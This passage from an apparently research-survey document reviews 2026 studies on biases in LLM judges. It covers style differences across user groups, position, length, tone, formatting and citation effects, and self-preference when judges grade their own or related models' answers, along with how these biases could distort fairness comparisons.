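Differences in phrasing can be much subtler than a dialect. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's English, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?") and "we" in place of "I". The other was more direct. Four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemma 2, then answered both versions.

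The study's main measures are all direct counts or formulas. The women-associated prompts generally produced text that was easier to read, with shorter words and a less formal style. In a follow-up test with GPT-4, the job applications averaged 34 on the Flesch scale for women-associated prompts and 31 for direct prompts, a difference of less than half a school grade.

The paper also describes the answers to women-associated prompts as shorter, but the evidence for this is weak. In the main experiment, word count differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails. In the follow-up, those emails averaged 201 words for women-associated prompts and 212 for direct ones, which was not significant, and the job applications averaged 284 words for both. The earlier example assumed a difference of 80 words. Its invented judge, which adds half a point for every 100 words, would turn the 11-word difference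 here into a gap of about 0.05 points.

Van Koevering and Field argue that the models were not simply mirroring the prompts. For instance, a prompt's reading level explained at most about a quarter of the variation in the answer's reading level. This doesn't rule out mirroring, because the average difference between the two sets of answers is also small. The cause hardly matters for comparing judge scores, since a judge biased against simple prose will mark it down either way.

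A more serious problem is that the prompts may not match. Three raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites kept the original task, but they also found the women-associated versions less realistic, at 3.35 out of 5 against 4.33. In one case, a student had asked for help writing an email to a professor about a homework grade. The women-associated version asked for guidance on how to write the email and included two tag questions. A system could reasonably respond with advice instead of a draft, in which case the two versions would differ in intent as well as style.

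In a small test within the study, GPT-4 acted as a judge and compared 105 pairs of the resulting documents. It rated the writer of the direct-prompt version as more competent 25 times and the other writer 11 times, with 67 ties. This is circular as evidence that the styles differ, but it hints that a judge may react to the differences the researchers counted. The test covered only GPT-4's documents and no emails.

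### When a different style suits the user

It is sometimes appropriate to answer two groups differently. If a tenant who is still learning English asks about a late fee, shorter sentences and plainer words may help, as long as the answer still covers the lease and the months when the landlord charged nothing. Correcting the tenant's verb tenses instead would be a misreading of the request. A difference in style is justified if the answer keeps the content the user asked for and if something in the request, or in the system's information about the user, gives a reason for the change.

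*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) gives examples of both kinds of change. The researchers had four models, including GPT-4o, give feedback on the same 600 essays by eighth-grade students while varying one sentence about the student. When the prompt described the student as an English language learner, the feedback used words such as "spelling", "verb" and "tense" more often, and "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" less often. Extra help with grammar could suit a learner. But fewer comments on the argument is a change of content, and the essay needed those comments just as much whoever wrote it.

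Feedback for students labelled Hispanic also shifted towards correcting their English, although the essays were identical and the label gave no information about language ability, so the models had adapted to a stereotype. After the researchers excluded common words and words specific to the essay topics, the 20 words most typical of the Hispanic condition rose from 1.7% to 3.7% of the feedback. Part of that increase comes from the selection, because the researchers chose the words for being more common in that condition. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers gave a student's name instead of a label, so the results with labels may overstate the effect when a system has to infer a user's group from their writing.

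Replies that copy a user's style may not suit them either. In the study by Fleisig and colleagues, one speaker of African American English was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing the dialect, while a Nigerian English speaker was glad that the replies resembled how people like them respond.

### Evidence on current models

None of these studies tested a leading commercial chatbot from 2026. The text studies that included commercial models used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and the 2024 Claude Opus. Zhou and colleagues cover many more models, but all are open-weight, and the evidence of differences in organisation and vocabulary comes from an LLM judge.

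The older results are not enough to predict whether a newer system will answer user groups in different styles. GPT-4 showed no significant drop on the science questions where Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user, so systems of the same generation can differ widely. Newer models may have lost the mocking tone that the MIT researchers found but kept the differences in reading level, which users are less likely to notice or complain about. An evaluator who already has a system's answers to matched prompts can at least measure their length and reading level for each group, which takes almost no extra work and gives results for the system under test.

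## Do judges favour an answer for its position, length or tone?

Giving one user group longer or warmer answers distorts the scores only if the judge reacts to length or warmth. The weight b in the score equation represents this reaction. Early research found that judges tended to favour long answers and answers in a particular position. Judges from 2026 show almost no position bias and tend to give padded answers lower scores, but emotional tone still changes many of their verdicts.

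### The first tests and CALM

Zheng and colleagues described position and verbosity bias in 2023, and other researchers soon found the same problems. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) summarises this work. Saito and colleagues found in 2023 that LLM judges favour longer answers more than people do. In 2024, Wang and colleagues showed that swapping the order of two answers could change which one a judge preferred. The same year, Dubois and colleagues proposed a way to correct for answer length in AlpacaEval, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions.

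Ye and colleagues then collected twelve biases in CALM, a benchmark published in 2025. CALM starts from pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. It adds an irrelevant cue, such as a fake reference or an angry tone, and checks whether the judge changes its verdict. Several of the biases affected even strong judges.

Two features of CALM's design can hide a judge's bias. In the released data the better answer always comes first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score. CALM also tends to attach cues to the worse answer. A judge biased against padding, for example, would still reject the worse answer after it was padded, so the judge would seem unaffected.

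Lukassen and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers and added tests in which the better answer had the padding or the citation. They ran these and nine of CALM's twelve tests on seven LLM judges. Two of the judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were also used in CALM in 2024, and the other five were models from 2026.

### Separating bias from chance

Each test compares a judge's verdicts before and after a perturbation, a single change to the prompt that should not affect which answer is better. The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same. A low rate doesn't prove bias, because a judge may also change its verdict when given the same prompt again.

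Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B shows why this matters. It changed about 15% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, but it also changed about 9% when the researchers simply sent the original prompt a second time. Only the difference, 6 verdicts in 100, counts as an effect of position. Lukassen and colleagues call this difference the excess:

> excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge receives the original prompt twice. For Qwen3.8-27B, the excess is 0.91 − 0.85 = 0.06.

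The excess can slightly understate a bias. Suppose a judge changes 10 verdicts in 100 by chance and a cue changes 20. Chance will reverse about 2 of those 20 and change about 8 of the other 80. The researchers would see 26 changed verdicts and calculate an excess of 16 instead of 20. They call an effect a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 verdicts in 100.

The position test used 439 questions on topics from programming to role play, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The citation tests used 150 of these questions. The padding and tone tests used mathematics and science questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers to each, one deliberately less clear and coherent than the other. Every judge received a prompt with instructions to ignore the order and length of the answers and to give a short explanation before the verdict.

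The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts for the tests that matter most here:

| Judge | Answers swapped | Padding on worse answer | Padding on better answer | Emotional tone on either answer | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 37 | 16 | 7 | 17 | 13 | 7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 21 | 2 | 4 | 30 | 12 | 14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) | 3 | 3 | 19 | 38 | 32 | 29 |
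| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (2026) | 3 | 1 | 14 | 29 | 14 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 1 | 1 | 13 | 31 | 9 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | 6 | 0 | 10 | 35 | 12 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | 6 | 1 | 17 | 35 | 12 | 26 |

### Position

The 2026 judges showed almost no position bias in this test. Their excess was at most 6, and none met the researchers' threshold for a bias. Both 2024 judges favoured whichever answer came first. Moving an answer to second place lowered its share of their verdicts by 22 to 42 percentage points.

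Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, also found little position bias, in five slightly older judges that included GPT-4o. He showed each judge two identical answers and measured how much more often it chose the first than the second. On a scale from -1 to 1, every judge scored within 0.04 of zero. Differences in test design may explain why Lukassen and colleagues found an excess of 21 for GPT-4o. Soumik's judges could call a tie, the obvious verdict on two identical texts. Lukassen and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between two different answers, and a preference for the first place is more likely to decide a close call when the judge can't call a tie.

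Other results look worse for recent judges, partly because they include verdicts that changed by chance. The July 2026 audit *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* swapped the order of the answers in a set of deliberately misleading pairs. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts, while four releases of MiniMax's M2 model changed between 11.7% and 14.7%. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones changed fewer verdicts (a correlation of -0.96), so the audit describes stronger judges as less biased but not unbiased. Its 14.7% is almost the same as the raw rate for Qwen3.8-27B, which fell to 6% after accounting for verdicts that changed when the same prompt was repeated. Chance probably explains less of the audit's figure, because its settings kept random variation low, but the audit didn't repeat prompts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

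*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which measures the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after a change to the judge's input. Moving the better answer from first to second place reversed 8% to 10% of these verdicts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, 25% for Kimi K2, 46% for the small Qwen3-8B and 53% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These rates include changes by chance, but the differences between judges are too large for chance to be the main explanation. An evaluator who uses a small or old judge to save money can still expect considerable position bias.

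Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, a new type of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. At the median, a 2026 LLM judge costs 37 times as much. All eight typed decision models in the study also had a position bias, with an excess of 8 to 24. Two of them are versions of Qwen3.8-27B, so building a judge on a recent LLM doesn't guarantee that it ignores position.

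### Length

CALM used GPT-4-Turbo to lengthen answers without improving them, by adding relevant but redundant phrases. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the worse answer 13 percentage points more often when that answer was padded, and the better answer 9 points more often when the better answer was padded. By contrast, the 2026 judges chose the better answer 10 to 19 points less often when it was padded, and their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85%.

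CALM's test would not have detected this change of direction, because it pads only the worse answer. In that test, the 2026 judges have an excess of 0 to 3 and look almost neutral about length.

Marking down padding can be reasonable, since a reader may still prefer the more direct of two equally correct answers. Lukassen and colleagues count the changed verdicts as bias because the prompt told judges to ignore length and because the padding should not have made the clearer answer worse than the muddled one, though they didn't ask people whether it had.

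Soumik's results differ more between judges. He used 50 pairs made up of an answer and a version about 2.8 times as long, which was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. The right verdict was a tie. A judge's score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -0.12 |
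| GPT-4o | -0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

The three positive scores are large. Claude's preference for brevity is less certain, since -0.12 amounts to a net six pairs out of 50.

Both studies found GPT-4o, the only judge they share, close to neutral on length, so they may disagree mainly because their other judges differed. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the longer answer in one study, while Gemini 3.8 Flash marked padding down in the other. Google may have changed how its models react to length, but the methods also differed. Soumik's basic prompt was minimal, whereas the other prompt told the judge to disregard length. An elaboration may also seem more useful to a judge than a string of redundant phrases. Only a test of both models on the same pairs could separate these explanations.

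JudgeBiasBench found a preference for longer answers in every LLM judge it tested. Lengthening the worse answer and shortening the better one turned 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts into wrong ones, 23% of DeepSeek-R1's, 31% of o4-mini's and 66% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. These models are older than the five from 2026, and changing both answers creates a stronger contrast than padding one. The original pairs were also harder to judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 89% of them right, while the 2026 judges got about 97% right on CALM's mathematics and science questions, so a small preference for length could change more verdicts.

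The true rates in JudgeBiasBench might be higher still. Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human preference, in order to discard those in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured longer answers in Soumik's test, so it may have removed some of the pairs in which length was most persuasive. Only 291 of the 500 length pairs remained, the fewest for any of the twelve biases.

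Soumik also cut 25 comprehensive answers to about 40% of their length, and each of the five judges preferred the full version in 88% to 100% of cases. A judge that scores a long answer higher may therefore be responding to what it covers rather than to its length. In an answer to a tenant's question about a late fee, the extra content could be the part that shows understanding.

### Tone, citations and formatting

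CALM's tone test has GPT-4-Turbo rewrite an answer as cheerful, sad, angry or fearful while keeping its content and length. One angry answer to an arithmetic problem about two cars opens, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" When the better answer had one of these tones, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%. Cheerful rewrites of the better answer changed a median of 44% of verdicts, sad ones 75%, fearful ones 76% and angry ones 80%.

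These are the largest effects in the study, but tone may not be responsible for all of them. Both answers reached the right result, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. An outburst in the middle of a calculation could make it less clear, which would give the judge a reason to change its verdict. Whether a verdict changed also depended mainly on the particular rewrite, as some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. Lukassen and colleagues say that only human ratings of the same pairs could show whether the rewrites changed more than the tone.

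Two studies found that LLM judges rarely favour an answer for its emotional tone. When JudgeBiasBench added emotion to the worse answer, 3% to 8% of correct verdicts became wrong for its four strongest judges. When Lukassen and colleagues gave the worse answer an emotional tone, only 1% or 2% of verdicts changed at the median. JudgeBiasBench never adds emotion to the better answer, so it can't detect judges that penalise an emotional tone.

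CALM's sample answers suggest that its accuracy measure can reward a bias against casual language, which matters for comparisons between user groups. In a problem about the price of a pen, the supposedly worse answer is correct but ends "the pen's a dollar, dude". Another correct answer, to a question about number sequences, compares the steps to hopscotch. GPT-4-Turbo had to make both answers less clear and coherent, and did so with slang or a chatty style. A judge biased against casual language would often choose the "better" answer and get credit for accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues don't discuss this problem, and a few samples can't show how common it is. Still, high accuracy on these questions is weak evidence that a judge treats casual and formal answers alike.

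The 2026 judges also mark down answers with citations, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewards them. Adding a citation to the better answer lowered the 2026 judges' median accuracy from 67% to 31%, while adding one to the worse answer raised it to 89%. The judges may be right to penalise these citations, because all of them were invented and some were absurd, such as one that credited Nelson Mandela with a remark about a young bird leaving its nest. The result is therefore weak evidence of how judges treat an answer that cites a real housing statute.

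Formatting may matter more than length. Soumik showed five judges the same content in two versions, one with headings and bullet points and one in plain prose. Four judges clearly favoured the formatted version, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, and GPT-4o favoured it slightly, at +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to establish what people in general prefer, but the gap between them and the judges is wide. In JudgeBiasBench, attractive formatting on the worse answer led Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2 to misjudge 12% to 22% of the cases they had originally judged correctly.

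Reading a judge's explanations is unlikely to reveal such reactions. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one of two answers as written in 1950 and the other in 2025. On factual questions, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates.

### What the tests leave out

Lukassen and colleagues tested only pairwise judging, whereas a comparison of user groups usually relies on pointwise scores. This difference matters for tone and padding. In a pairwise test, a judge biased against a sad tone changes its verdict only if the sad answer would otherwise have won. Pointwise scoring involves no rival answer, so the same bias could lower the score of every sad answer, good or bad. But the effect might also be small, because the judge has no neutral version to compare with the sad answer.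 The pairwise results don't show which is more likely or give a value for b in points per 100 words.

Each of their questions also had an answer known to be better. They warn that the results may not apply to judgements where no answer is known to be better, such as whether an explanation would help a lay reader, which may depend more on tone and style. Scoring intent understanding is often this kind of judgement, particularly if the evaluator has no written statement of what the user wanted.

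CALM includes a test that adds a note such as "Assistant A identifies as Black" after the answers. For the 2026 judges, these notes had an excess of at most 2, about the same as a note identifying the assistant as a software engineer. This is reassuring, but Lukassen and colleagues say that nobody should use the test to certify a judge as fair, because the note gives an identity to the assistant instead of the user and states it outright. Real identities are more likely to show in names, topics or dialect, so a judge could ignore every such note and still misread "I be paying my rent a few days late".

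### Consequences for comparing user groups

None of these studies compared scores between user groups, so the consequences for such comparisons are inferences from how judges treat individual answers.

The direction of a false gap caused by length should depend on whether the judge favours longer or shorter answers. In the earlier false-gap example, the judge put Standard English speakers 0.7 points ahead, 0.4 of them for longer answers and 0.3 because it misread African American English. If the judge instead penalised longer answers at the same rate, Standard English speakers would lose 0.4 points for length. The two errors would then nearly cancel, and speakers of African American English would be 0.1 points ahead.

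The hidden-gap example changes even more. The judge in that example rewarded the long answers to speakers of African American English just enough to hide that the system understood them less well. A judge that penalised length by the same amount would take off 0.8 points for the extra length and another 0.8 for the misunderstanding, giving a measured gap of 1.6 points when the true gap is 1. An evaluator who replaced an old judge with a new one between two rounds of testing could report that the system had become much less fair when it hadn't changed.

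These examples assume that the extra words are padding. If one group's answers are longer because they cover more of what the users asked, a higher score may be deserved. If they are longer because the system repeats itself or explains things nobody asked about, the effect on the score depends on whether the judge favours long or short answers. Word counts alone can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator who finds a difference in length should also read a sample of the answers. Length-controlled scoring, which adjusts scores for length after judging, can't distinguish them either.

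Tone could create a gap if a system is more apologetic or effusive with one group. A chatbot might apologise repeatedly to a user who writes in broken English before giving the same explanation it would give anyone else. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test apologies or ordinary warmth. Their sad tone is perhaps the closest to an apology and their cheerful tone to warmth, but GPT-4-Turbo's rewrites are probably much more dramatic than a chatbot's reply about a late fee would be. It seems reasonable to expect 2026 judges to mark down a strongly emotional answer, but it is unknown how they would score one extra "I'm sorry to hear that".

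Formatting could have the same effect even if nobody notices a difference in tone. Suppose a system replies to formal requests with headings and lists, and to chatty ones with plain paragraphs. A judge with the preference Soumik measured would give higher scores to the answers for formal writers, even if the system understood both groups equally well. A short program can check for this difference in formatting by counting the headings and bullet points in each group's answers.

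In pairwise judging, the order of the answers creates a false gap between user groups if it depends on the group. If an evaluator always placed the answer to the Standard English speaker first, GPT-3.5 Turbo would favour that group, but most 2026 judges would hardly do so. Putting each group's answers first equally often removes the advantage on average. Pointwise judging scores each answer separately, so answer order can't distort the scores, although the order of the levels in a rubric may still influence them.

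An evaluator who runs the judge in both orders and records a tie when the verdicts disagree can create a false difference between user groups. Suppose system X should win 70% of its comparisons with another system in both groups. The verdicts disagree on 10% of group A's pairs and 30% of group B's, perhaps because the answers to group B are closer in quality. If a tie counts as half a win and X wins 70% of the remaining pairs, its win rate is 68% for group A and 64% for group B. X would seem to serve group B less well, even though its true win rate is the same for both groups.

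Such ties can be common even when a judge has no preferred position. Under this rule, 32.8% of the pairs Claude Sonnet 4 judged in one of Soumik's tests counted as ties, though it may have called some of them a tie in both orders. The rule can also discard correct verdicts. On pairs where one answer was clearly better, it lowered the accuracy of three of his five judges by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points. An evaluator who uses the rule should therefore report the share of ties for each user group alongside the win rates.

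## Do judges favour answers that resemble their own?

A judge's scores may also depend on how closely an answer resembles its own writing. Self-preference means favouring its own answers more than their quality justifies. Family preference is the same tendency towards related models, such as a smaller model from the judge's developer. Either can affect an evaluation when the judge and the tested system come from the same company. Researchers have measured self-preference many times since the inconclusive test by Zheng and colleagues in 2023, and in 2026 they disagreed about how much of the measured preference is real.

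### Possible reasons

One proposed reason that LLM judges favour their own text is that they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text (summarised in Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*). This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference.

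Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri instead proposed that judges favour familiar text, meaning text with low perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model). A model's own text tends to have low perplexity because the model wrote it by picking tokens (words or parts of words) it rated as probable. If familiarity is the cause, a judge doesn't need to recognise its own work to favour it, and it should favour another model's answer just as much if that answer is equally predictable.

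A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang et al., 2025) compared judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of three other LLMs, which matched human annotators on 74 of 100 test cases. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers. It preferred them to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while the three other LLMs preferred them 54.5% of the time. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers 50% of the time, would have suggested mild self-preference.

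### Guessing on hard questions

A comparison with outside judges can still make poor judgement look like bias. A judge that guesses at random picks its own answers half the time, and if they deserve to win less often, the excess looks like self-preference. Chen and colleagues reported an excess of 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14B version, and concluded that larger models are less biased.

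Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) used a control to measure self-preference in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than an opponent's, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the opponent's, and repeated the vote. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

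On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5% and for other models' wrong answers with 35.2%, so poor judgement explains almost all of its apparent self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62% and for other models' with about 43%, a gap of about 19 points that poor judgement does not explain.

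Across all the tests, this control explained 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Judges differed widely, and in the average, those that were harder on their own wrong answers offset those that were easier on them. On a set of mathematics problems, the average reduction was 99%, but Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 points, based on only 20 problems.

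The control also reverses the finding about size. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave its own worse answers 49.8% of the vote and other models' worse answers almost the same share, so it was probably guessing. On the same general instructions, the surplus was 4.9 points for the 7B version and 11.9 for the 32B. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a different method, pairing answers with nearly equal quality scores. It also found that stronger models were often no less biased, and sometimes more. The quality scores came from two LLMs, which could themselves be biased.

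### Self-preference under a rubric

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges favour their own answers even when grading against objective yes/no criteria. They used 12 models that both wrote and judged the answers. On programming problems, each criterion was a test that the code had to pass. On an instruction-following benchmark, the criteria were rules such as "no commas". In both cases, a program could check whether an answer met the criteria. For medical chat, where a program couldn't, the reference was a majority vote of five LLM judges.

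The researchers counted how often each judge wrongly passed a failed criterion, and divided the rate for its own answers by the average rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio above 1 indicates self-preference. GPT-5 had the highest ratio on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Own failures that GPT-5 passed | Unrelated models' failures that GPT-5 passed | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
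| Programming | 38.0% (128 of 337) | 1.9% | 20.2 (16.6 to 24.6) |
| Instruction following | 21.9% (7 of 32) | 14.9% | 1.5 (0.5 to 2.5) |
| Medical chat | 8.3% (998 of 12,054) | 5.4% | 1.5 (1.4 to 1.6) |

Other judges had much smaller ratios. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78 on programming, and Llama 4 Maverick's was 0.71 on medical chat, so it was stricter with its own answers. On instruction following, only two judges showed a statistically significant preference.

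A strong model's coding mistakes may be subtler and so harder for any judge to catch. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with other strong models one at a time, using only tests that both models had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as the other model's, depending on the model. The "narcissists" paper used a similar control, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Much of the self-preference that earlier studies reported, mostly in older models, was probably poor judgement, but some strong judges do seem to favour their own work.

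The rubric study also tested the proposed causes on nine open-weight judges. It sorted answers into quarters by their perplexity to each judge and compared the judge's own answers with other models' answers in the same quarter. In the quarter with the lowest perplexity, where answers were most predictable to the judge, the ratio was 1.48 for programming, 1.03 for medical chat and 0.94 for instruction following. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to give reliable ratios. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect in programming, although a judge's own answers could still be more predictable than the others within a quarter.

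Self-recognition was a better explanation on programming. The ratio was 1.88 when judges said that they had written their own code and 0.72 when they failed to recognise it. But a judge might claim code because it looks correct, so the favourable verdict could be the cause of the recognition rather than its result. On instruction following, recognition made little difference.

Self-preference also varied with the criterion. In medical chat, it was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria with no particular theme. The odds ratio was 6.5, but its size is very uncertain because the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 38. Judging whether an answer addresses what a tenant meant to ask is probably more like applying communication criteria than like running a programming test.

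### Labels without a writing style

Chae and colleagues removed writing style as a factor by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose story elements instead of writing stories. Each model picked 20 elements that would make a good story from a list of 200, each one sentence long, and did this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality and three other criteria, without being told which model had made them. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

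Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. For Kimi K2.6 the gap was 1.09 points, but most other judges also scored Kimi's selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after an adjustment for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, with two judges excluded because they gave nearly everything the same score. An analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them also found no significant average preference. However, the effect varied substantially from judge to judge, so an evaluator who uses only one of these judges can't assume that it has no self-preference.

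In a second experiment, the researchers told the judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher. The selection's real source made no significant difference. A smaller test used research proposals that a separate model had first rewritten in a uniform style. In that test, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility.

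The experiment shows that what a judge is told about who wrote an answer can change its scores. It can't show whether judges favour their own prose, because the main task contained no text they had written. Most evaluators can avoid the effect of authorship labels by leaving them out, but doing so wouldn't remove a writing style that is familiar to the judge.

### Related models

A judge might also favour answers from other models in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied this with four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers of every pair of families in both orders, which produced 9,312 verdicts. No judge scored its own answers.

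Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same answers, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and a Qwen judge might support them more than other families' answers for that reason alone. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average. All four families received more support from their own judge than from the others, with gaps ranging from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The effect did not shrink when the researchers accounted for human verdicts on a subset of the answers.

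Familiarity may explain part of this. Answers from a judge's own family were more predictable to it, with a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for other families' answers. Controlling for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since some other property could make answers both more predictable and more likely to be preferred.

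These judges are much less reliable than the 2026 models in the position tests. Swapping the order of the two answers changed their choice of winner in 55.4% of pairs. The study counted those pairs as ties, which removes the effect of position but may also hide some of the judges' preference for their own model family. Its figures are therefore a poor guide to how strongly a current judge favours answers from models in its own family.

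### When self-preference changes a group gap

If a judge adds the same bonus to all of a related system's answers, the bonus does not change the gap between user groups, unless scores reach the end of the scale. The same is true of any constant error. This follows from arithmetic, but whether the bonus is the same for both groups is an empirical question.

A fixed bonus would also cancel if the evaluator ranked several systems by the size of their gaps, because each gap compares a system only with itself. But Pombal and colleagues found a different kind of preference, in which GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures more often than those of other systems. This lowered its specificity for its own answers, which shrinks a gap.

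On the programming problems, GPT-5's specificity was 0.62 for its own answers and 0.98 for unrelated models' answers. Suppose these figures also held for judging intent understanding, with a sensitivity of 0.95 for every system. If the true gap between the user groups was 15 points for GPT-5 and 10 points for an unrelated system, the measured gaps would be 8.6 and 9.3 points. GPT-5 would look like the fairer system even though it was less fair. With the error rates from medical chat, the measured gaps would be 13.0 and 9.0 points, which would rank the systems correctly. None of these studies measured such error rates for intent understanding, so the size of the problem is unknown.

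Self-preference could also distort the measured gap between user groups for a single system if it varies with the style of the answers. Chen and colleagues provide indirect evidence that it might. When they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same "attractive" style, the excess votes that Llama-3.1-8B gave its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. If a system writes in its usual style to one group and imitates the casual style of another, a related judge may favour the answers to the first group more. However, the rewriting may also have made the answers more equal in quality, in which case random guesses would produce less apparent self-preference. The experiment also applied the same style to both answers and didn't compare user groups.

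How familiar answers are to the judge may vary little in practice between users of different English dialects. Fleisig and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered nearly everyone in something close to Standard American English, so most of its answers would be about equally familiar to a related judge. Familiarity could vary more between answers in different languages. Awuni and colleagues and Chae and colleagues worked only in English, so their results don't show whether perplexity explains how judges score answers in other languages.

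### Misreadings that the judge and the system share

Related models may also make the same mistakes. Suppose a system misreads "I be paying my rent a few days late" and replies with steps for paying on time. A judge that reads the sentence correctly will notice that the reply doesn't address what the tenant meant, but a judge from the same model family, perhaps trained on similar text, may misread the sentence in the same way and conclude that the system understood the tenant.

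When a judge misreads a request the same way the system did, it accepts a wrong answer, which can hide a real gap between groups. A misreading that only the judge makes can instead create a false gap. Suppose the system misunderstands 20 of 100 requests in Standard English and 30 of 100 in African American English, and the extra ten all involve the habitual "be". If the judge also misreads the habitual "be" but makes no other errors, it will report that the system understood 80% of the requests from each group.

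Some of what researchers call self-preference could come from a model misreading a problem the same way when it answers and when it judges. A model that misunderstands a programming problem may write code for the wrong problem and then, as the judge, accept that code for the same reason. This might partly explain why GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failed solutions, but the study can't separate it from a preference for its own style. In the "narcissists" paper, the main findings held when Roytburg and colleagues used only those answers from other models that contained the same mistake as the judge's, so agreement with the mistake doesn't seem to explain all of the remaining self-preference.

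Their control counts a vote for another model's wrong answer as poor judgement instead of self-preference. That makes sense for measuring bias, but when the goal is to evaluate understanding, a judge that accepts a misreading because it made the same one gives a wrong score no matter which model wrote the answer.

Choosing a judge from another model family may not be enough to avoid this bias. Pombal and colleagues examined criteria that every model's answer had failed, so any pass was an error. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement among five judges from different families was 0.31 for instruction following (only 60 verdicts per judge) and 0.15 for programming (1,850 per judge). Both figures are above chance, so the judges made some of the same mistakes.

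Of these results, this one comes closest to testing shared misreading, but it concerns whether answers met stated criteria, not what users meant. It is still an inference that a related judge would misread the same dialect requests as the system. A direct test could take requests that dialect speakers agree the system misunderstood, show the system's answers to both related and unrelated judges, and count how many each judge passes.

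## Can a judge score understanding separately from good writing?

An evaluator can add an item such as "understood the user's intent, 1 to 10" to a rubric that already covers fluency, but this helps only if the judge can score understanding separately from the other criteria. Human raters often struggle to do this. A teacher who enjoys an essay's style may also give its argument more credit. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression affects scores that should be independent.

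### How a fluency gap becomes an understanding gap

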